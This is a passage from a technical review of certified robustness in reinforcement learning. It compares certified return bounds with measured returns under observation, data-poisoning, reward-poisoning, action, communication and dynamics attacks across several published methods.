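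The resulting loss is proportional to max(0, m − lead), where m is the range of Q-values in the current training batch. It penalises nearly every step where the two best actions are close.

Adding this loss to ordinary Q-learning makes the network overestimate its Q-values, because it can easily increase the lead by inflating the highest one. Wang and colleagues solve this with "policy imitation". A reference network learns the Q-values in the usual way from noisy observations. The primary network, which later plays the game, learns to choose the same actions as the reference network while also widening its lead. For Atari games, they train the reference network for 10 million steps, then copy it and train the copy for another million.

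The second step of the approximation is a heuristic, because the radius formula for single actions applies to noise-averaged policies, while CAMP's certificates are for noise-sampled ones. A larger lead should still help, because a fresh draw of noise is then less likely to change the action. The heuristic cannot invalidate the certificate, since Wang and colleagues compute it from the trained agent's returns.

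The next table compares the results with those from training with Gaussian noise alone. The clean returns come from separate agents trained and tested without noise.

| Task | σ | Where CAMP raises the bound most clearly | Clean return, CAMP / baseline | GPU hours, CAMP / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, one frame | 0.2 to 1.0 | budgets of 0.2 to 0.8 | 200.0 / 199.9 | 0.98 / 0.47 |
| Cartpole, five frames | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.0 at σ = 0.4, where it doubles | 195.8 / 199.5 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
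| Highway | 0.4 to 2.0 | at every σ | not reported | 13.8 / 7.0 |
| One-point Pong | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.25 | 0.91 / 0.90 | 27.9 / 12.7 |
| Freeway | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.15 to 0.40 | 4.00 / 4.00 | 29.8 / 14.6 |
| Bank Heist | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0 to 0.30 | not reported | 20.1 / 19.6 |

The gains are large in Cartpole and Highway but small in the Atari games. In Freeway, there is little room for large gains at the upper end of the budget range, because with σ = 0.1 and B = 0.4, the DKW margin alone limits any agent to a certified return of about 0.15 out of 4.

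The doubled bound in Cartpole probably reflects better play under noise more than any special resistance to attack. The doubling begins at a budget of 0.2, which is only 0.5σ. For a single probability to double from 40% to 80% at that budget, the probability without an attack must rise from 60% to 91%. The training curves fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues report that at higher noise levels, CAMP reached higher returns than the baseline, and reached them sooner.

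CAMP also took about twice as much computing time in every task except Bank Heist. The paper has no baseline with equal training time, so part of the gain could come from the extra training.

Over 10,000 games of Cartpole, the smallest Q-value lead was 0 for the baseline agents and usually above 0 for the CAMP agents, but never more than about 0.0002. This is a weak test of whether the method works as intended, because the minimum over so many steps is close to zero for almost any agent. The average lead, or the share of steps where noise changes the action, would be a better test.

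### Did CAMP narrow the measured gap?

Wang and colleagues also attacked their agents, and CAMP agents kept a higher return than the baseline in most settings. So both the certified bound and the return under attack tended to rise. The paper plots them in separate figures and gives no values for the difference, so CAMP's effect on the gap is only partly clear.

The gap may have grown in Highway, where the baseline agents lost much of their return once the attack budget reached 0.4, while the CAMP agents that had trained with noise were unaffected. In the Atari games, most agents already did well under attack, so their returns under attack had less room to rise. A higher bound there should narrow the gap, but only slightly.

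The attacks were also weak. They were the PGD attack of Kumar and colleagues and APGD, a version that reduces its step size as it goes, saving some of the budget for later frames. The paper's scripts, which cover Cartpole, set the threshold for attacking a frame to zero, so the attacker also uses its budget on unimportant frames. Wang and colleagues give this early use of the budget as one reason the attacked returns are so far above the certified bounds.

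The certified bounds and the returns under attack may not describe the same agent. The printed attack algorithm does not add smoothing noise to the frame before the agent acts. If the experiments followed it, the returns under attack come from agents without smoothing, and comparing them with the certified bounds does not measure the gap.

Comparisons with earlier papers don't help much either. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the certified and attacked returns that Kumar and colleagues had reported for training with Gaussian noise, and suspect that differences in the software library and pixel scaling are the cause. If such details change the baseline, comparing a bound from one paper with an attacked return from another is a poor way to measure slack.

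### Removing the noise before acting

S-DQN, the agent of Sun and colleagues, addresses the σ trade-off by denoising each frame before choosing an action. This does not weaken a smoothing certificate, because the theorem covers anything the agent does with a noisy frame. A good denoiser can therefore raise the clean return without reducing σ or the budget the certificate covers.

S-DQN's high clean return in Freeway suggests that this works, but the agent still lost most of that return under a large attack designed to account for the noise. On the simulated robots, S-PPO did better than ordinary PPO without an attack and under the strongest attack, and training it against a learned attacker raised both returns further. The agents improved, but these results don't show that the gap narrowed, because the attacks far exceeded the budgets that smoothing can certify.

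### Training agents to avoid risk

Li and colleagues change only the training objective, keeping the noise and the network the same. They train agents to maximise the exponential utility with different values of β, then compare the agents' certified bounds. A more negative β makes the agent avoid bad episodes more strongly, even if that lowers its mean return. They call this the first effort to raise return certificates instead of only computing them, although CAMP had already raised them in 2025.

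The value of β used in training can differ from the one in the certificate. In Lunar Lander, Li and colleagues certify each agent's mean return and its exponential utility at β = −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. Risk-averse training generally raised all four bounds, most clearly at large budgets. The bounds rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. They also rose and then fell in Cartpole and the machine replacement problem.

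Risk aversion can raise even the bound on the mean. Policy smoothing's formula, for example, magnifies rare failures, so an agent that gives up a little of its average score to avoid them can have a higher certified mean.

In the machine replacement problem, a machine wears out through ten levels, and at each step the agent either waits or repairs it. A repair costs 2 before the last level and 5 at the last level. The best policy is to repair the machine whenever its wear exceeds some threshold. Risk-averse training lowers that threshold, so the agent repairs the machine earlier.

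Li and colleagues explain that an agent with a lower threshold is more likely to make the same decision when its observation is wrong. The costs suggest a more direct reason. An attacker does the most harm by making a worn machine look healthy. If it hides one level of wear from an agent that repairs at level 5, the repair comes at level 6, still well before failure. An agent that waits until level 8 has no such reserve. With a very low threshold, the agent pays for so many early repairs that its return suffers without any attack. (The printed wear probabilities stop one level short of failure, so the machine would never fail and the best policy would be never to repair it. The experiments presumably used a corrected version.)

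The exact turning point between −0.7 and −0.8 is less reliable than the general pattern, because each curve describes one trained policy and DQN training is erratic. Wang and colleagues warn that their agents' quality may vary with the GPU used for training. The turning point also depends on how the rewards are scaled, because multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect as multiplying β by 10. These results therefore don't justify choosing a β of −0.7 for other tasks.

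Li and colleagues report no attacks on their agents, so we can't tell from their results whether risk-averse training narrows the gap. Attacking the machine replacement agents would be a good test, because the agent observes a single number and chooses between two actions. One could therefore calculate the true worst case almost exactly and see whether it rises with the certified bound.

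## Do certificates against other kinds of attack show the same gap?

An attacker can also lower an agent's return by corrupting something other than its observations, such as its training data, its actions, the messages it receives from teammates or the physics of its environment. Certificates exist for all of these attacks, but few come with the test results under attack needed to measure the gap.

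| Attack | What the budget counts | Attack run against the certified agent | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, voting policies | trajectories added or removed | none reported | unmeasured |
| Poisoned data, private training | trajectories or single steps changed | two attacks on rewards | 20 to 53 points, clean return 87 |
| Changed actions | actions changed per episode | one heuristic attack | plotted without values |
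| Changed observations in a team | ℓ2 change per agent and step | PGD | zero in 10 of 12 cases |
| False messages | messages changed per step | learned attackers | no numerical bound to compare |

### Voting among policies trained on separate data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recorded episodes, called trajectories, without playing the game itself. An attacker can teach it bad behaviour by adding false trajectories to the recordings. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave the first computable return bounds against such poisoning, and it shares a tree search with CROP.

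COPA splits the data into, say, 50 parts and trains a separate policy on each. A hash of each trajectory's contents determines its part, so adding a false trajectory cannot move any of the others. At each step the 50 policies vote on the action. The budget K is the number of trajectories added plus the number removed, so replacing one trajectory counts as 2. An attacker with budget K can corrupt at most K policies, and the proof assumes that the attacker controls every corrupted policy's vote.

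Suppose three actions have 20, 20 and 10 votes. To make the third action win, the attacker must take votes from both leaders. With K = 6 corrupted policies, the third action can reach 16 votes, but bringing both leaders down to 16 would take 8. With K = 7, it can reach 17, and bringing both leaders down to 17 takes only 6. (Ties can shift these numbers slightly.) Comparing the third action with one leader at a time would give K = 5, which is too low. COPA uses the exact count to list the possible actions at each state, then searches the resulting tree for the lowest return, with the same restrictions as CROP-LoRE but without noise or sampling error. The searches covered 400 steps of Freeway, 75 of Breakout and 30 of Highway.

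Wu and colleagues prove that the list of possible actions is tight when the policies vote on the current state alone. The return bound can still be loose, because the search does not track which policies the attacker has corrupted. In an invented game with three policies and three steps, policies 1 and 2 vote for the good action at the first step, 2 and 3 at the second, and 1 and 3 at the third. Each good action earns one point. An attacker who corrupts one policy can spoil only the two steps where that policy votes for the good action, so the true worst case is 1 point. But the vote is 2 to 1 at every step, so the search treats all three steps as spoilable and returns a bound of 0.

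The assumption that one false trajectory gives the attacker full control of a policy is probably a larger source of slack. The Freeway data contain 121,892 trajectories, or about 2,400 for each of 50 policies. One false trajectory among 2,400 is unlikely to have that effect on a policy trained by an ordinary algorithm. The tightness proofs allow any learning algorithm, including one that lets a single trajectory determine the policy, much as policy smoothing's proof allows any game. The COPA experiments include no poisoning attack, so they don't show how much lower than necessary the bounds are.

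### Training that limits the influence of each trajectory

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses differential privacy instead of voting. During training, the method caps how far any one trajectory can push the network's weights, then adds Gaussian noise to each update. A few false trajectories can then only slightly change the probability of learning any particular policy. A variant does the same for single steps of a trajectory. The certificates also cover games with randomness and continuous actions, neither of which COPA's search can handle.

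Let J be the mean return after clean training, b the highest possible return and 0 the lowest. If the training is private with parameters ε and δ for the given number of changed trajectories, the mean return after poisoned training is at least

e^(−ε)(J − bδ).

This ε measures the influence of the data and is not a per-step budget. The average covers random training runs as well as episodes, so a policy from a single training run may do worse than the bound.

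The strength of the certificate depends heavily on the formula used to compute it. Liu and colleagues also use Rényi differential privacy, which tracks more precisely how privacy loss accumulates over many updates. For the same noise level in Freeway, the older accounting certified that an action stays the same for an average of 0.7 changed trajectories, while the Rényi version certified this for an average of 58.7.

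The formula above can be improved without retraining. The privacy guarantee also applies to the shortfall, b minus the return, so poisoning can raise the mean shortfall to at most e^ε(b − J) + bδ. With b = 100, J = 87, e^ε = 1.5 and δ = 0.01, the published formula guarantees a mean return of 57.3, and the shortfall version guarantees 79.5. In this example, the shortfall version is better when the clean mean J exceeds about 60% of the maximum, and a defender can always use whichever guarantee is higher.

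### How much poisoned data can each method tolerate?

Liu and colleagues report that their method keeps at least half the return in Freeway when 7.17% of the trajectories are poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. This almost 900-fold difference is misleading because the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. The smaller dataset has 976 trajectories, and COPA's figure cannot refer to it because 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of a trajectory.

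| Game and method | Trajectories in the data | Certified share | Number of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, COPA | 121,892 | 0.008% | about 10 |
| Freeway, private training | 976 | 7.17% | about 70 |
| Breakout, COPA | 209,049 | 0.0075% | about 16 |
| Breakout, private training | 3,648 | 2.05% | about 75 |

Measured in numbers of trajectories, private training's advantage over COPA is about sevenfold in Freeway and fivefold in Breakout. The advantage doubles if the attacker replaces trajectories, because COPA counts each replacement twice. With 50 policies, COPA can never tolerate a budget above 25, because a budget that large can overturn a unanimous vote. More data therefore only lowers the percentage of false trajectories COPA can tolerate, unless the defender also trains more policies. Private training should tolerate more false trajectories as the dataset grows, because each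 one is used in a smaller share of the updates.

Liu and colleagues ran private training and COPA on the same data and got similar clean returns. In Freeway, the action certificates covered an average of 58.7 changed trajectories for private training and 10.1 for COPA. In Breakout, the averages were much closer, at 7.6 and 6.6.

### A measured gap for poisoned data

Liu and colleagues also attacked their own agents in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The data contained 2,000 trajectories, and the clean return was 87.0. One attack replaced the rewards in some trajectories with random numbers, and the other reversed the sign of the rewards.

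| Share poisoned | Random rewards | Reversed rewards | Certified bound | Smallest measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 | 19.7 |
| 20% | 75.9 | 61.0 | 23.2 | 37.8 |

At 10%, the stronger attack caused about half the loss that the certificate allows, and at 20% it caused about 40%. Both attacks are far weaker than the budget permits, because they leave the recorded states and actions unchanged, while the certificate also covers attackers who invent whole trajectories. An attacker who chose which trajectories to corrupt, or invented false ones tailored to the learning algorithm, might lower the return considerably further. Attack slack could therefore account for a large part of this gap, as it does for attacks on observations.

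Two problems make the certified bounds less reliable. With 500 episodes at 99.9% confidence, the DKW margin is 8.7% of the range of returns, and the printed formula adds this margin when it should subtract it. If the code does the same and returns range from 0 to 100, correcting the sign would lower the bound from 48.8 to below 40 and widen the gap. The margin also assumes independent episodes, but the 500 episodes come from only 50 trained policies, ten from each.

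### When can an attacker poison rewards cheaply?

For one class of problems, theory settles whether an attack is possible. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that learns over T episodes while an attacker alters the agent's rewards to make it adopt a target policy. The attack's budget is the sum of all its changes to rewards, and the attack counts as small if this budget grows more slowly than T.

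The result covers linear Markov decision processes (linear MDPs), in which a list of features describes each state and action, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The attacker looks for false reward weights that satisfy two main conditions. At every state the target policy visits, its actions must have higher Q-values than all alternatives by some margin, and the rewards for those actions must stay unchanged. An agent that learns well will then settle on the target policy, and the attacker needs to change rewards only in the increasingly rare episodes in which the agent tries something else.

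A convex quadratic program finds the largest possible margin. If the margin is positive, the program's solution gives a working attack. If it is zero or negative, no attack using limited manipulation can make every competent learner adopt the target policy. The proof shows that a standard learning algorithm with no special defence resists such attacks.

Features can protect an agent by linking the rewards of different actions. Suppose an agent chooses once between a target action with reward 0.4 and a better action with reward 0.8, and an attacker wants it to choose the target without changing the target's reward. If both rewards depend on a single feature, with values 0.5 and 1, its weight must stay at 0.8 to leave the target's reward unchanged. The better action then keeps its reward too, so the attack fails. If each action has its own feature, the attack succeeds because the attacker can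 lower the better action's reward to 0 without affecting the target's.

In this setting, every case is either provably robust or open to a known attack. But the test gives only a yes or no for one target policy over a long run of learning, not a return at a given budget. To bound the return, one would have to rule out every policy whose return is below the bound. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied the test to deep reinforcement learning tasks, after learning an approximate linear description of each one. They found that the predictions matched how hard the tasks were to poison, but warn that the guarantee may not hold for the original environment.

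### Changed actions

ReCePS, the divergence-based method for noise-sampled policies, also covers an attacker who changes some of the agent's actions. The attacker's budget is the number of actions changed in an episode. To smooth its policy, the agent takes a wrong action with some probability at each step, so a few changes by an attacker are hard to distinguish from the agent's own random ones. Mu and colleagues use the Rényi divergence here and otherwise compute the bound as before.

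The next table gives the best guarantee such noise can provide in a game with two actions if the agent, acting under the noise, succeeds in 95% of unattacked episodes. The values come directly from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and a bound from a single Rényi divergence can be no higher.

| Actions changed | Success rate, 10% random changes | Success rate, 30% random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 88% |
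| 2 | 15% | 73% |
| 3 | 3% | 60% |

Useful guarantees against even a few changes thus need a lot of noise, and an agent that takes the wrong action 30% of the time is unsuitable for most tasks. The certificate also applies only if the attacker changes the intended action before the random change is made. An attacker who controls the motor can override the final action, which removes the noise and makes the certificate inapplicable.

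Mu and colleagues tested this certificate in Cartpole with an attacker that intervenes when the Q-values of the best and worst actions differ by more than a threshold. They plot the attacked return next to the bound but give no numerical values for either. The attack is a heuristic that does not plan how to spread its changes over the episode, so the plotted gap includes an unknown amount of attack slack. The grid calculation proposed above for Cartpole would also work here if the state included the number of remaining changes.

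### Teams of agents

In an earlier paper, *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) certified teams of agents that share one reward. The attacker may change each agent's observation at every step by up to a given ℓ2 size. Each agent's certified radius comes from a vote over 10,000 noisy copies of its observation, as in image classification. When a statistical test cannot confirm an agent's action, a tree search also tries the runner-up action. The lowest return in the tree is the bound on the team's return.

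They ran PGD against two teams in Checkers, a two-agent game, and two in Switch, a four-agent game, at three noise levels. The bound equalled the attacked return in 10 of the 12 cases. Both exceptions were for the same Switch team, which had a bound of 14.4 and an attacked return of 19.4 in one case, and a bound of 14 and an attacked return of 14.4 in the other.

These small gaps are weak evidence that the certificate is tight. The budgets were the smallest radii found in each search, mostly between 0.01 and 0.04, so the attacker could change few actions or none. One budget appears as 0.284, probably a misprint for 0.0284. Both Checkers teams had the same return at every noise level. The other team in Switch scored −20 in all three tests, as one would expect from a team that fails even without an attacker.

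The bound can also fail when agents have three or more actions. For an unconfirmed action, the search computes a radius within which the favourite and the runner-up together keep at least half the votes. But a third action could still win with 49% if those two had 26% and 25%. Only a combined share of at least two thirds rules this out. The search can therefore miss an action that an attacker within the budget can force. The half-vote threshold may also account for part of the advantage over CROP-LoRE that Mu and colleagues report in single-agent Freeway.

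### False messages from teammates

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022; not the group behind S-DQN) certifies an agent that relies on messages from its teammates. At every step, the attacker can rewrite fewer than half of the messages however it likes. The attack budget is measured in messages, so a small change uses as much of it as a complete forgery.

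The agent learns to act on a random subset of its messages. When deployed, it computes an action for every possible subset and takes the most common one, or the median if actions are continuous. With eight messages and subsets of two, there are 28 subsets. If two messages are false, 15 subsets contain only true messages and 13 contain at least one false one. If at least 14 subsets give the same action, at least one of them must therefore contain only true messages.

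If the winning action has enough votes at every step, an attack cannot push the return below the lowest return the agent could get from true messages with the worst choice of subsets. Finding the value of this bound would require searching all sequences of subsets, of which there are 28 to the power of the number of steps. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating it from ordinary episodes, but the estimate may be too high because a sample can easily miss the worst sequence.

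For continuous actions, their theorem subtracts

(ε_R + γV_max ε_P)/(1 − γ)

from the clean return. Here ε_R and ε_P limit how much the reward and the distribution of the next state can vary among the actions that clean subsets support, and V_max is the largest possible value in absolute terms. At γ = 0.99, an ε_P of 0.01 is enough to subtract 99% of V_max. In a deterministic environment, two actions that lead to even slightly different states give an ε_P of 2, the maximum, so the bound is vacuous for most simulated robots.

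Sun and colleagues tested agents in two tasks, collecting food and managing an inventory, against learned attackers that were stronger than most of the attacks used on smoothed agents. With one or two false messages, which the certificate covers, the defended agent's return stayed close to its return without an attack. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that ignored messages. The main experiments give no numerical bound to compare with these returns, so the gap is unmeasured, but the results suggest that the worst-case return may be far above anything the theorem for continuous actions can guarantee.

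### Changed dynamics

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities in an ordinary model with a set of possible ones. The budget is the size of that set, such as the largest share of probability that may move from one outcome to another. The worst-case value of a fixed policy at state s satisfies

V(s) = R(s) + γ · min over P in U(s) of Σ P(s′)V(s′),

where R(s) is the expected reward and U(s) is the set of allowed distributions for the next state s′. In a small model, one can solve this equation by iteration.

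If the attacker can choose the transitions separately at each state, the calculated bound is the exact worst-case return. The calculation also identifies the most harmful transitions. An agent run in a simulator with those transitions gets the certified return on average, so the measured gap is zero apart from sampling error. Large or continuous tasks require approximate values, which, like learned Q-values, are not certified bounds unless their error is also bounded.

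A gap can still appear if the simulation tests a narrower set of changes than the proof covers. Suppose a robot makes 10 moves along a path. Wind from the left gives it a 10% chance of falling on each of five moves, and wind from the right does the same on the other five. If the wind keeps one direction, the robot succeeds 59% of the time. If the proof covers winds that change before any move, its bound is 35%. Testing both fixed directions would leave a gap of 24 percentage points, even though the bound is exact for the winds the proof covers.

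The same mismatch can arise in robotics if a proof allows a different friction at every state while the tests fix one friction for the whole episode. A fair test would let the simulator change the friction during the episode, or the proof could assume one unknown but constant friction. The constant-friction assumption is more realistic, but it makes the bound harder to compute because the worst friction can no longer be chosen separately for each state.
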